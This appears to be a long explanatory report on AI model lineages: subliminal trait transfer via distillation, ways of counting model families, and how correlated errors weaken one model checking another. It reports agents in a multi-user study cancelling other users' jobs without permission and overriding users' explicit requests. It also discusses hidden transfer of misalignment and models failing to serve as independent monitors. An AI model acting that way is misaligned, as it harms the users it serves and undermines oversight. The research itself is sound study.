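Later experiments show that a shared base is not necessary for inheritance. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Some shared their initial random weights but not the order of their training data, some shared only the order, and some shared neither. The published versions that supposedly had different initial weights turned out to have the same ones, so the researchers trained two replacements.

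Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal. The teachers then produced number sequences, and each student trained on 10,000 of them. The researchers measured the probability that the student gave to the animal's name in 50 new sentences, and subtracted the probability given by a control student trained on numbers from an unaltered model. They repeated the experiment with OLMo, another family of models, varying the training dataset instead of the order of the data.

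Transfer depends heavily on training settings, so the experiments covered thousands of combinations. A run counted as showing transfer if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control with the same pair of models and the same animal. The table gives the share of runs that passed this test and, for those runs only, the median gain in percentage points.

| What the two base models share | Pythia: runs passing | Pythia: median gain | OLMo: runs passing | OLMo: median gain |
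|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data order (Pythia) or dataset (OLMo) only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer does occur between models that share neither. In Pythia, 5,010 of those runs passed, whereas randomly relabelling treated and control runs produced more than 586 passes only 5% of the time. Preferences also transferred between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures. There, 14% of runs passed, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

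The median gains are harder to interpret because they exclude every run that failed the test. When only 19% of runs pass, their median is a poor guide to how a typical run would do. The mix of animals also differs between rows. Dogs gave much larger gains than most other animals, and they made up 55% of the Pythia runs that shared only starting weights but 25% of those that shared neither. For dogs alone, the median fell by a little under half, from 10.4 to 5.6, while the median for all animals fell by 87%, from 6.0 to 0.8.

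Tang and colleagues also made a fairer comparison that included the failed runs and matched the students' training settings. For dogs, sharing only the starting weights raised the average gain by 6.8 points over sharing neither. Using the same model as teacher and student raised it by 45.4 points. Most of the advantage in Pythia therefore came from the teacher and student being copies of one trained model, and a smaller part came from their shared random starting weights.

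That smaller part bears on whether a shared random start should count as common ancestry. Two Pythia models trained separately from the same random weights soon diverge so much that Spanner can barely detect that they are related, which is a reason to ignore the shared start. But if the shared start makes one model more likely to pick up the other's hidden traits, it may still matter for safety. The OLMo results do not settle this. The same model again did best, but sharing only the starting weights gave no detectable advantage over sharing neither.

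These findings are consistent with the theorem, which shows that a shared start is enough to move a student towards its teacher, but not that it is necessary. They do contradict the stronger claim that transfer happens only between models with the same base. Cloud and colleagues looked for a reliable change in preference, while Tang and colleagues searched a wide range of settings for rare successes. Transfer between unrelated models seems possible but usually weak. In Pythia, the largest effects between different models often appeared only after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text, though there was little such decline in OLMo.

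Part of the signal may simply be how often the teacher writes each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn in the same proportions as the first numbers the teacher wrote. In Pythia, when teacher and student shared a base, the random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. In OLMo they produced 5% to 36%, so the order and context of the numbers seem to matter more there.

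### When the student sees the teacher's probabilities

A developer with full access to the teacher can use more than its finished text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a passage, and the teacher supplies the probability it would give every possible next token at each point. The student then adjusts its own probabilities to match. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed from teacher to student this way whether or not the models shared starting weights or data, with no consistent advantage for copies of the same model. In a wider test, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 series.

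This form of transfer is often easier to explain than the owl experiment. The passages never mention bears, but the teacher's list of probabilities includes one for the word "bear", so the student can learn the preference directly from it. One version of the training used only the teacher's most likely tokens. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 tokens for animal names from that version, transfer fell sharply. Almost none remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, but some survived between copies of the same model, perhaps through related words.

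The owner of a closed model can get such complete probabilities from it, though outsiders usually cannot. A company could therefore pass a trait from one generation of its models to the next even if it trained each from new random weights. This may be one reason separately trained models from the same laboratory behave alike, though nobody has shown that it explains the resemblance among Qwen models.

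The effect also depends on which model is the teacher. Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model in the test, up to one with 2.8 billion weights, but picked up little from any of them. Tang and colleagues found similar differences with number sequences, even between models of the same size. In 13 of the 30 pairs in the on-policy test, a teacher made from a different base model had more effect than one made from the student's own base. How easily a trait passes between two models is therefore a poor measure of how closely they are related. These results also weaken the proposed ancestry test for closed models. A strong effect through number sequences would still suggest a common base, but a weak one could come from unrelated models, and the absence of an effect could mean only that the student learns such traits poorly.

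### How accurately traits pass on

Even when teacher and student are copies of one model, the student may not acquire exactly its teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities and measured how much more likely the student became to name each of the 30. A teacher that preferred emerald, for example, could increase the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

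The teacher's own trait gained the most in about 25% of the 900 cases, compared with about 3% (one in 30) if the gains were random. In the other 678 cases, some other trait gained more. In 508 of those, at least one of the traits that gained more was from the same group as the teacher's, such as a colour of similar hue. The student seems to inherit a general leaning more dependably than an exact preference.

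All of these experiments used simple preferences, except those on misalignment. A complicated flaw, such as a habit of deceiving users only in certain circumstances, might transfer less easily or not at all. The misalignment result is a reason not to assume this, but the student and teacher in that case shared a base model.

### Whether a teacher counts as a parent

A definition based on descent could treat the teacher as an additional parent, as it treats the models in a merge. R1-Distill-Llama-8B would then descend from both Llama and R1. But web pages now include a lot of text written by AI, so almost any new model learns something from older ones, and counting every such influence would put nearly all new models in one lineage. It would make more sense to count a teacher only if its outputs substantially changed the student. R1 would pass that test for reasoning, though perhaps not for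 behaviour in general.

Models distilled from R1 partly resemble bacteria that acquire a resistance gene from a distant relative. Such a bacterium stays in its own species, but a doctor choosing an antibiotic still needs to know about the gene. Similarly, the distilled models' weights place them in the Qwen and Llama families, but their reasoning comes from R1, which belongs to neither.

DeepSeek published the facts needed to establish this. A developer that trained on a rival's closed model without permission would have good reason to hide such facts, and outsiders would struggle to prove what it had done. Comparing weights would not help, and similar answers could result from similar training data. The rival might learn from its logs that someone had collected millions of answers, but it would need the developer's training records to see directly how they were used.

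Someone choosing one AI to check another should ask about teachers as well as base models. Suppose R1 often used an invalid shortcut that happened to give the right answer. Keeping only solutions with correct answers would not remove the shortcut, and all six models distilled from R1 could learn it from the same examples, whether they started from Qwen or Llama. Comparing weights would show two separate families, but a Llama student might still overlook the same bad argument as a Qwen student.

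## How the number of lineages depends on the definition

The definitions of a lineage give different counts even for a few models with well-documented origins. This example uses eight: Kimi K2.5, Composer 2, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B, and the two student models that DeepSeek made by training the 7B Qwen and 8B Llama models on R1's output.

Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training its earlier text model, Kimi K2, on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Moonshot started the part that processes images from the weights of an existing image model, SigLIP-SO-400M. Cursor then used Kimi K2.5 as the base for Composer 2. DeepSeek trained R1 from its own base model, and Alibaba and Meta did their own pretraining for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so none of these three models started from another of the eight.

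Llama-3.2-1B started as a pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*, the company pretrained it on up to nine trillion tokens, using the token probabilities from two larger Llama 3.1 models as targets. The 8B model was one of these two teachers as well as the source of the initial weights.

The table shows each model's group under five rules. Under the last rule, a model is linked to another if it started from that model's weights or was trained on its outputs.

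| Model | Checkpoint | Developer | EU rule | Weight descent | Weights or outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | Moonshot | Kimi | Kimi | Kimi |
| Composer 2 | 2 | Cursor | Composer | Kimi | Kimi |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | DeepSeek | R1 | R1 | R1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4 | Alibaba | Qwen | Qwen | R1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5 | DeepSeek | Qwen | Qwen | R1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | Meta | Llama | Llama | R1 |
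| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7 | DeepSeek | Llama | Llama | R1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | Meta | Llama (uncertain) | Llama | R1 |
| Number of groups | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The table omits likeness and the ability to merge because no published study seems to have measured the output distances among all eight models or tried merging every pair.

### Two counts of five

Counting by developer and counting by the EU rule both give five lineages, but the groups differ. Counting by developer puts R1 with its two students, because DeepSeek made all three. The EU rule puts each student with its base model, because DeepSeek's training added far less than a third of the base's original compute. Each rule groups four of the 28 possible pairs among the eight models, but only one pair, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, is grouped under both.

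The classification of that pair is also the least certain under the EU rule. Under that rule, a provider's own changes do not create a new model, but Meta gave Llama-3.2-1B a long pretraining run of its own. If a regulator treated that run as the start of a new model, the count would be six, and the two rules would not agree on any pair.

Whether the students are new models is also debatable, because the one-third threshold is only a practical test. A regulator who thought that R1's reasoning examples had changed the base models significantly could count both students as new. Counting Llama-3.2-1B separately as well would bring the total to eight. The Act also covers only general-purpose models, so a regulator might exclude Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Composer 2, which are specialists.

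Counting Composer 2 as a separate lineage from Kimi looks safer. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports Lee Robinson's estimate of Kimi's share as a quarter of the pretraining, rather than a quarter of all training compute. On that reading, Cursor's continued pretraining would have used about three times as much compute as Kimi's pretraining, before counting Cursor's reinforcement learning.

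Measured relationships can also give a different count from documented ones. Ritch's weight distance does not detect the link between Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, so someone who relied on it would put Llama-3.2-1B in its own line and count at least five lines of descent instead of four. This would be a third way of reaching five, with different groups from the other two.

### How a few links join many families

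The two models distilled from R1 reduce the number of lineages from four to two. One connects R1 to the Qwen line and the other to the Llama line, so Llama-3.2-1B is in the same group as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although neither was trained on the other's outputs or on R1's. If Moonshot had also trained Kimi K2.5 on R1's answers, all eight models would form one group.

Meta already has a rule similar to counting outputs as a link. Under its licence for Llama 3.2, anyone who trains a model on Llama's outputs and distributes it must put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. The same requirement applies to models that use Llama's weights, and the licence sets no minimum amount of training.

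A group that grows through chains like these can absorb nearly everything quite suddenly. Suppose there are $F$ separate families, and developers create $L$ links between families chosen at random, by merging or distillation. The average family then has $c = 2L/F$ links. In a large random network, no group contains a substantial share of the families while $c$ is below 1. Above 1, a single group contains a share $S$ of them, where

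$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}.$$

If links formed at random among 1,000 families, 400 links would leave no dominant group, but 1,000 would join about 80% of the families into one group, and 1,500 would join about 94%. In practice, developers tend to choose popular models, and a very popular teacher could join many families with fewer links.

Laufer and colleagues expect that something like this could happen on Hugging Face if merging becomes more popular, leaving nearly all its models in one connected group. How soon depends on which models people merge. Most merges combine models that are already in the same family, such as two Llama fine-tunes, because these merges work best. Distillation has no such restriction, so it is more likely to join otherwise unrelated families.

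One remedy is to ignore contributions below a minimum share of a model's weights. Kimi K2.5's vision encoder began as a model whose name suggests about 400 million weights, roughly 0.04% of Kimi's 1.04 trillion. Without a minimum, any other model with an encoder from the same source would count as related to Kimi. Even a 1% minimum would remove such links. South Korea's ministry effectively set the minimum at zero when it excluded Naver over a borrowed encoder.

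A minimum that applies only to direct parents still allows chains. If each model in a sequence gets 40% of its ancestry from the one before, every link passes a 10% test, but the fifth model has only about 2.6% of its ancestry from the first. It is better to trace each model's ancestry back to its founders, the models that did not come from any other. Let $w_{mp}$ be the share of model $m$ that comes from parent $p$. Then the share that comes from founder $f$ is

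$$a_m(f) = \sum_p w_{mp}\, a_p(f).$$

A founder has a share of 1 in itself. If the rule assigns a model to a founder only when that founder's share is more than half, chaining becomes impossible. A model's shares add up to 1, so at most one founder can have more than half, and no model can connect two groups. But a model with an even mixture of founders then belongs to no group, or has to form its own.

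A majority rule still requires a way to measure shares. R1's output made up a few per cent at most of the training data for the models distilled from it, so a majority rule based on data would keep them in the Qwen and Llama lines. R1's share could be much larger if it were measured by the source of their reasoning ability. All of Composer 2's main weights began as Kimi's, but Robinson estimates that Cursor supplied about three quarters of the training. If training compute determines the shares, Composer 2 leaves Kimi's line and the number of lines rises from four to five.

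### Counting at different dates

The number of lineages depends on the period even when the rule stays the same. The next table applies the five rules to whichever of the eight models their developers had released by each date.

| Released by the end of | Checkpoints | Developers | EU rule | Weight descent | Weights or outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| January 2025 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
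| March 2026 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

In January 2025 the number of models doubled and the number of lines of weight descent rose from two to three. But if training on outputs also counts as a link, the number of lineages fell from two to one, even though R1 came from a new developer, because R1 arrived with students built on both existing lines, which connected all three. The number of lineages did not recover until Kimi K2.5 joined the set.

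These counts cover everything released so far. A count of models in current use would change as companies replace their products. If Cursor replaced Composer 2 with the model it is training from scratch with SpaceXAI, the number of lines of descent would rise to five, while the number of developers would stay the same.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Most public models are much less famous than these eight, and nobody has investigated their origins individually, so Laufer and colleagues had to rely on the relationships that developers recorded on Hugging Face. In many of the resulting family trees, a popular base model has a large number of direct children but few later descendants. Others keep branching, and some are nearly 40 generations deep.

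The records usually treat different sizes of a model as separate bases. For example, Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B are the founders of two families in Laufer and colleagues' data, although Alibaba released both. This makes sense if Alibaba trained each size separately, but it would be wrong for a model like Llama-3.2-1B, which its developer made by cutting down a larger one.

Laufer and colleagues compared model descriptions and found that models in the same family were more alike than random pairs. Models of the same generation, such as siblings and cousins, also resembled each other, and sharing a generation usually mattered more for similarity than the number of links between two models. Grouping models by these descriptions could therefore put two siblings together and leave out their parent, which grouping by descent would never do.

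A child model's licence differs from its parent's in 15% of recorded links, and its listed task differs in 23%. If changes of task were independent, only about 27% of lines of descent would keep the same task through five generations. A change of licence does not affect how a model behaves. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive down the family tree, sometimes apparently in breach of the original terms.

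Benchmark scores give better evidence about behaviour. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) tried to predict models' scores by averaging those of their recorded relatives. In one test, on descendants of Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.61 for multi-step reasoning and 0.43 for difficult science questions, but only 0.18 for following instructions. The test set had just 18 models, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they fit the idea that fine-tuning changes how a model responds to instructions more than what it knows.

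Merges are rare across Hugging Face as a whole but common in some parts of it. In the Qwen2.5-7B family that Tamura and colleagues studied, 81 of 143 models were merges. These models came from a leaderboard, where developers compete for high scores and merging can achieve them with little compute. Tamura and colleagues gave every recorded link the same weight regardless of how much the parent contributed, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

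### Founders of vision models

*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* examines how families of language models in the Hugging Face records gained the ability to process images. The records show little sign that developers gradually converted text models by fine-tuning them. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text models, only 50 were vision-language models, which take both images and text. Of the recorded fine-tuning links that led to a vision-language model, 94.5% came from a parent that was already one.

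About 60% of vision-language models had no recorded parent. The study treats them as new founders whose descendants then spread the ability, but a model without a recorded parent may still have inherited its weights from an older one. The study notes that many vision-language models reuse a text model, and Kimi K2.5, built from Kimi K2, is a later example. If a developer adds vision to a text model privately and publishes only the result, the records may show a new family instead of a new branch of an old one. So conversion from text models is probably more common than 50 cases suggest.

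The study also measures how far a few parents dominate. If parent $i$ accounts for a share $s_i$ of the fine-tuning links between vision-language models, the effective number of founders is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

Ten equally popular parents give a value of 10, and a single dominant parent brings the value close to 1. The monthly value was low at first and rose later as more parents came into use, so this count also depends on the period chosen. The measure describes how popularity is distributed and does not show whether the models behave independently.

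The number of lineages also depends on what counts as a founder. In the study's list of the 15 most prolific parents, Donut, a document-reading model from Naver, has 28.2% of the links, and the top three have 48.9%. (The 15 shares add up to exactly 100%, so they are probably shares of these parents' links alone, which would overstate how dominant the leaders are.) Treating each checkpoint as a founder gives an effective number of about 7.8 founders. But four of the 15 are Qwen models from Alibaba, and six are Google models or copies of them. Grouping the list by original developer leaves seven founders, with an effective number of about 4.6.

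### How far to trust the records

Missing parent records are a much bigger problem for counting lineages than wrong ones. If the estimate that more than 60% of models document no parent also holds for Laufer and colleagues' 1.86 million models, over 1.1 million of them look like founders. Some are small models trained from scratch, but many must be descendants of other models. A child model's documentation is also, on average, about half as long as its parent's.

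Recorded parents seem to be mostly right. Ritch used Spanner to check 101 parent labels on Hugging Face and found two that didn't match the weights. Both models were at the maximum distance, 1.571, from their listed parents, so they appeared to be unrelated to them. One of them, Llama-3.2-0.5B-Instruct, lists a parent twice its size. If someone pruned that parent to make it and then trained it heavily, the label could be correct even though Spanner no longer detects the relationship, as with Llama-3.2-1B.

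Ritch also found models that were related to their listed parent but closer to another model. Eight training runs from one project listed Qwen3-1.7B, the version trained as an assistant, as their parent. They were at a distance of 0.287 from it, but only 0.003 to 0.004 from the base version. One pruned model listed the base version, but its remaining weights almost exactly matched the assistant's. These errors would distort a family tree but would not change the number of families, because the assistant descends from the base version. Ritch did not choose the 101 labels at random, so the error rate across Hugging Face could be higher or lower than 2%.

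For merges, a correct list of parents still doesn't show how much each one contributed. Bin Adil and Aamir estimate the shares from samples of the weights, and use a separate measure to decide whether a model is a merge at all. They compare the error that remains after fitting the best mixture, $e_{\text{mix}}$, with the error after fitting the best single parent, $e_{\text{one}}$:

$$\text{gain} = 1 - \frac{e_{\text{mix}}}{e_{\text{one}}}.$$

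The gain is close to 1 for a simple merge and about 0.4 for a merge that is later fine-tuned. An ordinary fine-tune can reach about 0.25, because adding any related model to the mixture improves the fit a little. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore call a model a merge only if its gain is at least 0.30.

Because of this caution, the tool gave no firm verdict on Monarch-7B, even though it closely recovered the model's published recipe. The gain was only 0.219 because two of the parents had changed from their common base in almost the same way and the merging method had added random noise.

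NeuralPipe-7B, a merge of two Mistral fine-tunes, was easier. Its gain was 0.78, and the estimated shares were 64% and 36%. Its creator varied the proportions from layer to layer, so each parent supplied all of the attention weights at one end of the network. The estimates for individual layers followed the published recipe closely, with a correlation of 0.999 for the attention layers. A majority rule would assign this model to the parent with 64%, although the attention weights in some layers come entirely from the other.

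The method cannot detect teachers, because a teacher supplies none of its student's weights. The count of two in the first table therefore depends on what developers disclose about the teachers they used. If Kimi K2.5 shared an undisclosed teacher with any of the six models outside its line, the count would fall to one.

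## Whether separate lineages are independent actors

Two models can belong to separate lineages under every definition given so far and still be poor checks on each other. They may overlook the same bug, or one company may own both and could switch them off together. The number of independent actors in a group of lineages therefore depends on which kind of independence matters.

Models have independent errors if a mistake by one gives no information about whether the other is mistaken. They have independent aims if each makes its own decisions to pursue a goal the other doesn't share. They are under independent control if no single person or organisation can retrain, redirect or shut down both. Two models can be independent in some of these ways but not others. Suppose two law firms on opposite sides of a case download the same open-weight model. The copies work towards opposite results and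 are controlled by different firms, but if one copy misreads a contract clause, the other probably will too.

### What a group with correlated errors is worth

Suppose $N$ models estimate the same quantity. Each model's error averages zero over many questions and has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $r$. If someone averages the $N$ answers, the variance of the result's error is

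$$\frac{1}{N^2}\left[N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\,r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1+(N-1)r\right].$$

The first term in the brackets comes from each model's own error, and the second from the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of different models. With $n$ fully independent models, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}.$$

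This equals $N$ when $r$ is 0, and 1 when $r$ is 1. As $N$ grows, it approaches a ceiling of $1/r$. At a correlation of 0.5, two models are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, ten are equivalent to 1.82, and the ceiling is 2. If the correlation varies from pair to pair, $r$ is the average correlation, provided the models' errors have equal variance.

Ecologists measure the diversity of a community in much the same way. The Leinster–Cobbold index, named after Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold, gives an effective number of species that is lower when the species are similar. Let $p_i$ be the share of individuals that belong to species $i$, and $z_{ij}$ the similarity between species $i$ and $j$, which is 1 for a species compared with itself. In the version called order 2, the index is

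$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_i \sum_j p_i\, z_{ij}\, p_j}.$$

The double sum is the expected similarity between two individuals drawn at random. If $N$ species have equal shares and every pair has similarity $r$, then $N$ terms equal $1/N^2$ and $N(N-1)$ terms equal $r/N^2$. The sum is therefore $[1+(N-1)r]/N$, and $D$ equals the effective number above. The two agree because the same double sum gives the error variance of a weighted average, relative to the variance of a single model.

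The index has the advantage of allowing for unequal shares. Three models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 independent models if people use them equally, but only 1.2 if one model handles 80% of the work and the others 10% each. When the models have nothing in common, the index reduces to $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, the formula for the effective number of founders among vision-language models.

Averaging answers is not the same as using one model to check another. A checker is useful only if it works on the occasions when the first model fails. If each model fails with probability $p$, and their failures have correlation $r$, then the probability that the checker fails when the first model does is

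$$p + r(1-p).$$

A checker that fails 5% of the time would miss one in 20 of the first model's failures if its own failures were independent of them. If the two models' failures had a correlation of 0.5, it would miss more than half.

### How often models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same answer on questions they both got wrong, which avoids mistaking shared skill for shared error. It covers 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 from HELM, a Stanford benchmark project. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice among those options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, against 12.7%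 for random choice.

These are rates of agreement, not correlations, so they cannot be used in the formula for the effective number. Two later studies do report correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The correlation between errors was 0.822 for GPT-4o and Claude, and about 0.75 for each of the other pairs. The mean of 0.771 makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the mean.

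Spiro concludes that the three models function as a single oracle with noise. The correlation alone doesn't support this, because the same outcome enters every model's error. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters choose their probabilities at random and independently, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.0625, so the correlation between their errors is

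$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.0625} = 0.8,$$

even though the forecasters have nothing in common. The figure of 1.2 is still correct as a measure of how much averaging helps, since averaging cannot remove the surprise in an event. It is weak evidence about how alike the models are.

Estimation questions avoid this problem because the answer is a fixed quantity. Fermi questions ask for a rough figure that one has to reason out, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) analysed 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 such questions. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into three parts:

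$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's overall bias, $c_j$ is the further error that all its answers to question $j$ share, and $u_{jk}$ is the error specific to answer $k$. Averaging several answers from one model shrinks only $u_{jk}$. The shared error $c_j$ accounted for about 91% of the variance in a typical model, so teams of 30 copies had errors only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's. Three rounds of debate, in which the copies read one another's answers, reduced the spread within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged.

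Answers from different models were less correlated, at 0.591. The table gives the resulting effective numbers. It includes two smaller sets of questions, one from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, and one about counting objects in containers.

| Answers compared | Correlation | Number of answers | Effective number | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chatbots' forecasts (Spiro) | 0.771 | 3 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
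| One model, main questions (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.906 | 30 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Different models, main questions | 0.591 | 30 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| Different models, Science Olympiad | 0.557 | 30 | 1.75 | 1.80 |
| Different models, objects in containers | 0.368 | 30 | 2.57 | 2.72 |

The last row is based on only 15 questions, but it shows how much the result can depend on what the models estimate. Using different models also had limited practical value. Teams of five models with similar accuracy had errors 6.6% smaller than teams of copies of one member, but none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than the best single-model team.

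### Whether hard questions explain the correlation

Unrelated models still tend to fail together if some questions are harder than others. Suppose every model answers 90% of easy questions correctly but only 30% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of each. Even if the models' mistakes on any given question are independent, the correlation across the whole test is 0.375. By the formula, no number of such models would count as more than 2.7 independent ones.

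Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this explanation on the same two leaderboards. They used a method that psychologists apply to exams, which gives each model an ability $\theta_j$ and each question a difficulty term $d_i$ and a factor $a_i$ for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct response is then

$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i),$$

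where $\Phi$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They applied this to each answer option separately, so a wrong answer that tempts every model counts as a feature of the question. With difficulty included, much of the apparent correlation between models disappeared, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

The adjustment can also hide real similarity. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard. Jo and colleagues found that OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when they estimated difficulty from those models alone, but similar when they added other companies' models to the sample. They also proved that a flexible enough account of questions and abilities can explain away any correlation. On the Hugging Face data, however, a more flexible version sorted the models into two clusters that seemed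 to reflect their developers and families rather than the subjects they were good at. At least some of the correlation there probably comes from shared origins.

If two models both fail on hard questions, using one to check the other fails where a check is most needed, whether the models share a blind spot or the questions are beyond every existing model. A differently trained checker could help in the first case, but no choice of model will help in the second.

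Models also err in the same direction, which difficulty in the ordinary sense doesn't explain. A hard estimation question should produce large errors in both directions. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After they removed this trend, different models' average errors on each question still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. The models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar text, and mistakes in the answer key were not the main reason.

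### Which models fail together

The evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family share errors far more than models from different families do, as they would if lineage were a good guide to independence. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the Hugging Face models, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time when both were wrong, compared with the 12.7% expected by chance. Having the same developer added about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture about 8. Shared origins therefore increase agreement on wrong answers, but most of the agreement above chance is present without them.

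More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some models may have a common origin that isn't public. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Fortuna and Bertalanič did not detect extra correlation within families, but with so few models, they could have missed a small effect. The result suggests that switching to a model from another family does not guarantee an independent second opinion, at least on estimation problems.

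Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor in the models' answers to unrelated prompts. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much structure the answers had in common. If $C(x)$ is the length of answer $x$ after compression, and $xy$ is the two answers joined together, the distance between them is

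$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}.$$

When two answers have similar structure, a compressor can reuse patterns from one to shorten the other, so the distance between them is small. Length and the mix of characters also affect compression, so Tieman and Markou shuffled each answer at random, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled versions could not predict.

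Pairs of models with a larger remaining distance chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks. After allowing for the models' accuracy and for differences in meaning between their answers, the average rank correlation was −0.216, a modest effect that accounts for less than 5% of the remaining variation. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the remaining distance was held fixed, so a second model whose answers seem to differ in meaning is not necessarily a better checker.

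Even a weak predictor can help choose a group of models. Under majority vote, five-model groups selected for diversity on this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups chosen at random. The improvement seems small relative to the remaining errors, but it is easy to obtain because the selection requires no access to weights and no labelled answers.

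These estimates come from particular sets of models. Spiro tested three chatbots that are now old, and 11 of the 15 models in the estimation study had fewer than 15 billion weights. Tieman and Markou's set is more recent and includes GPT-5.6. Kim and colleagues found that agreement rises with accuracy. If that continues, stronger models could be less independent than these figures suggest, though they would also make fewer errors. None of the studies measured whether different models deceive users or resist shutdown on the same occasions. That correlation matters more for arguments about rogue AI than any in the table, and it could be high even if the correlation on exam questions is low.

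### When copies of one model serve different users

Copies of a model share nearly all their errors, but they can still make separate decisions. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied what happens when each person has their own agent. In one set of tests, four to 16 researchers each gave an agent a list of jobs, all drawing on a shared budget that was too small for them. The agents could message one another. In a comparison condition, a single agent served all the researchers.

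Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so these were conflicts between copies. On the budget task, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 agent. Agents based on the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In another task, agents placed a shared food order or booking, and in 65% to 77% of runs at least one agent made an edit that went against another user's explicit request.

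Shared weights do not guarantee shared aims or smooth cooperation. Each agent started with its own user's request, which was enough to bring some copies into conflict. A team lead that ranked jobs by value could reduce the problem, and Claude agents directed this way in groups of four or eight did better than a single agent serving everyone.

In a simulated clinic, between 17 and 52 agents each tried to get an urgent appointment for one caller. Agents running on the same model tended to make the same kind of mistake, even though they worked for different people. When Claude Sonnet 5 agents failed to book a patient in time, they had usually offered an alternative, such as a waiting list or self-care advice. Opus 5 agents more often booked a later day.

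Paliskara and colleagues did not test teams that included different models, so the results don't show whether different models would have made up for one another's habits. The results also don't show how copies would behave if they had a common reason to work against their users.

### When one owner holds several lineages

Rival organisations can run identical weights, and a single owner can hold models with unrelated weights. According to DevOps.com, SpaceX, which also owns the Grok developer xAI, has bought Cursor. SpaceX therefore controls both Grok, which xAI presumably trained separately, and Cursor's Composer 2.5, which descends from Kimi K2.5, a model Moonshot controls. Composer 2.5 shares an owner with Grok but a lineage with Kimi.

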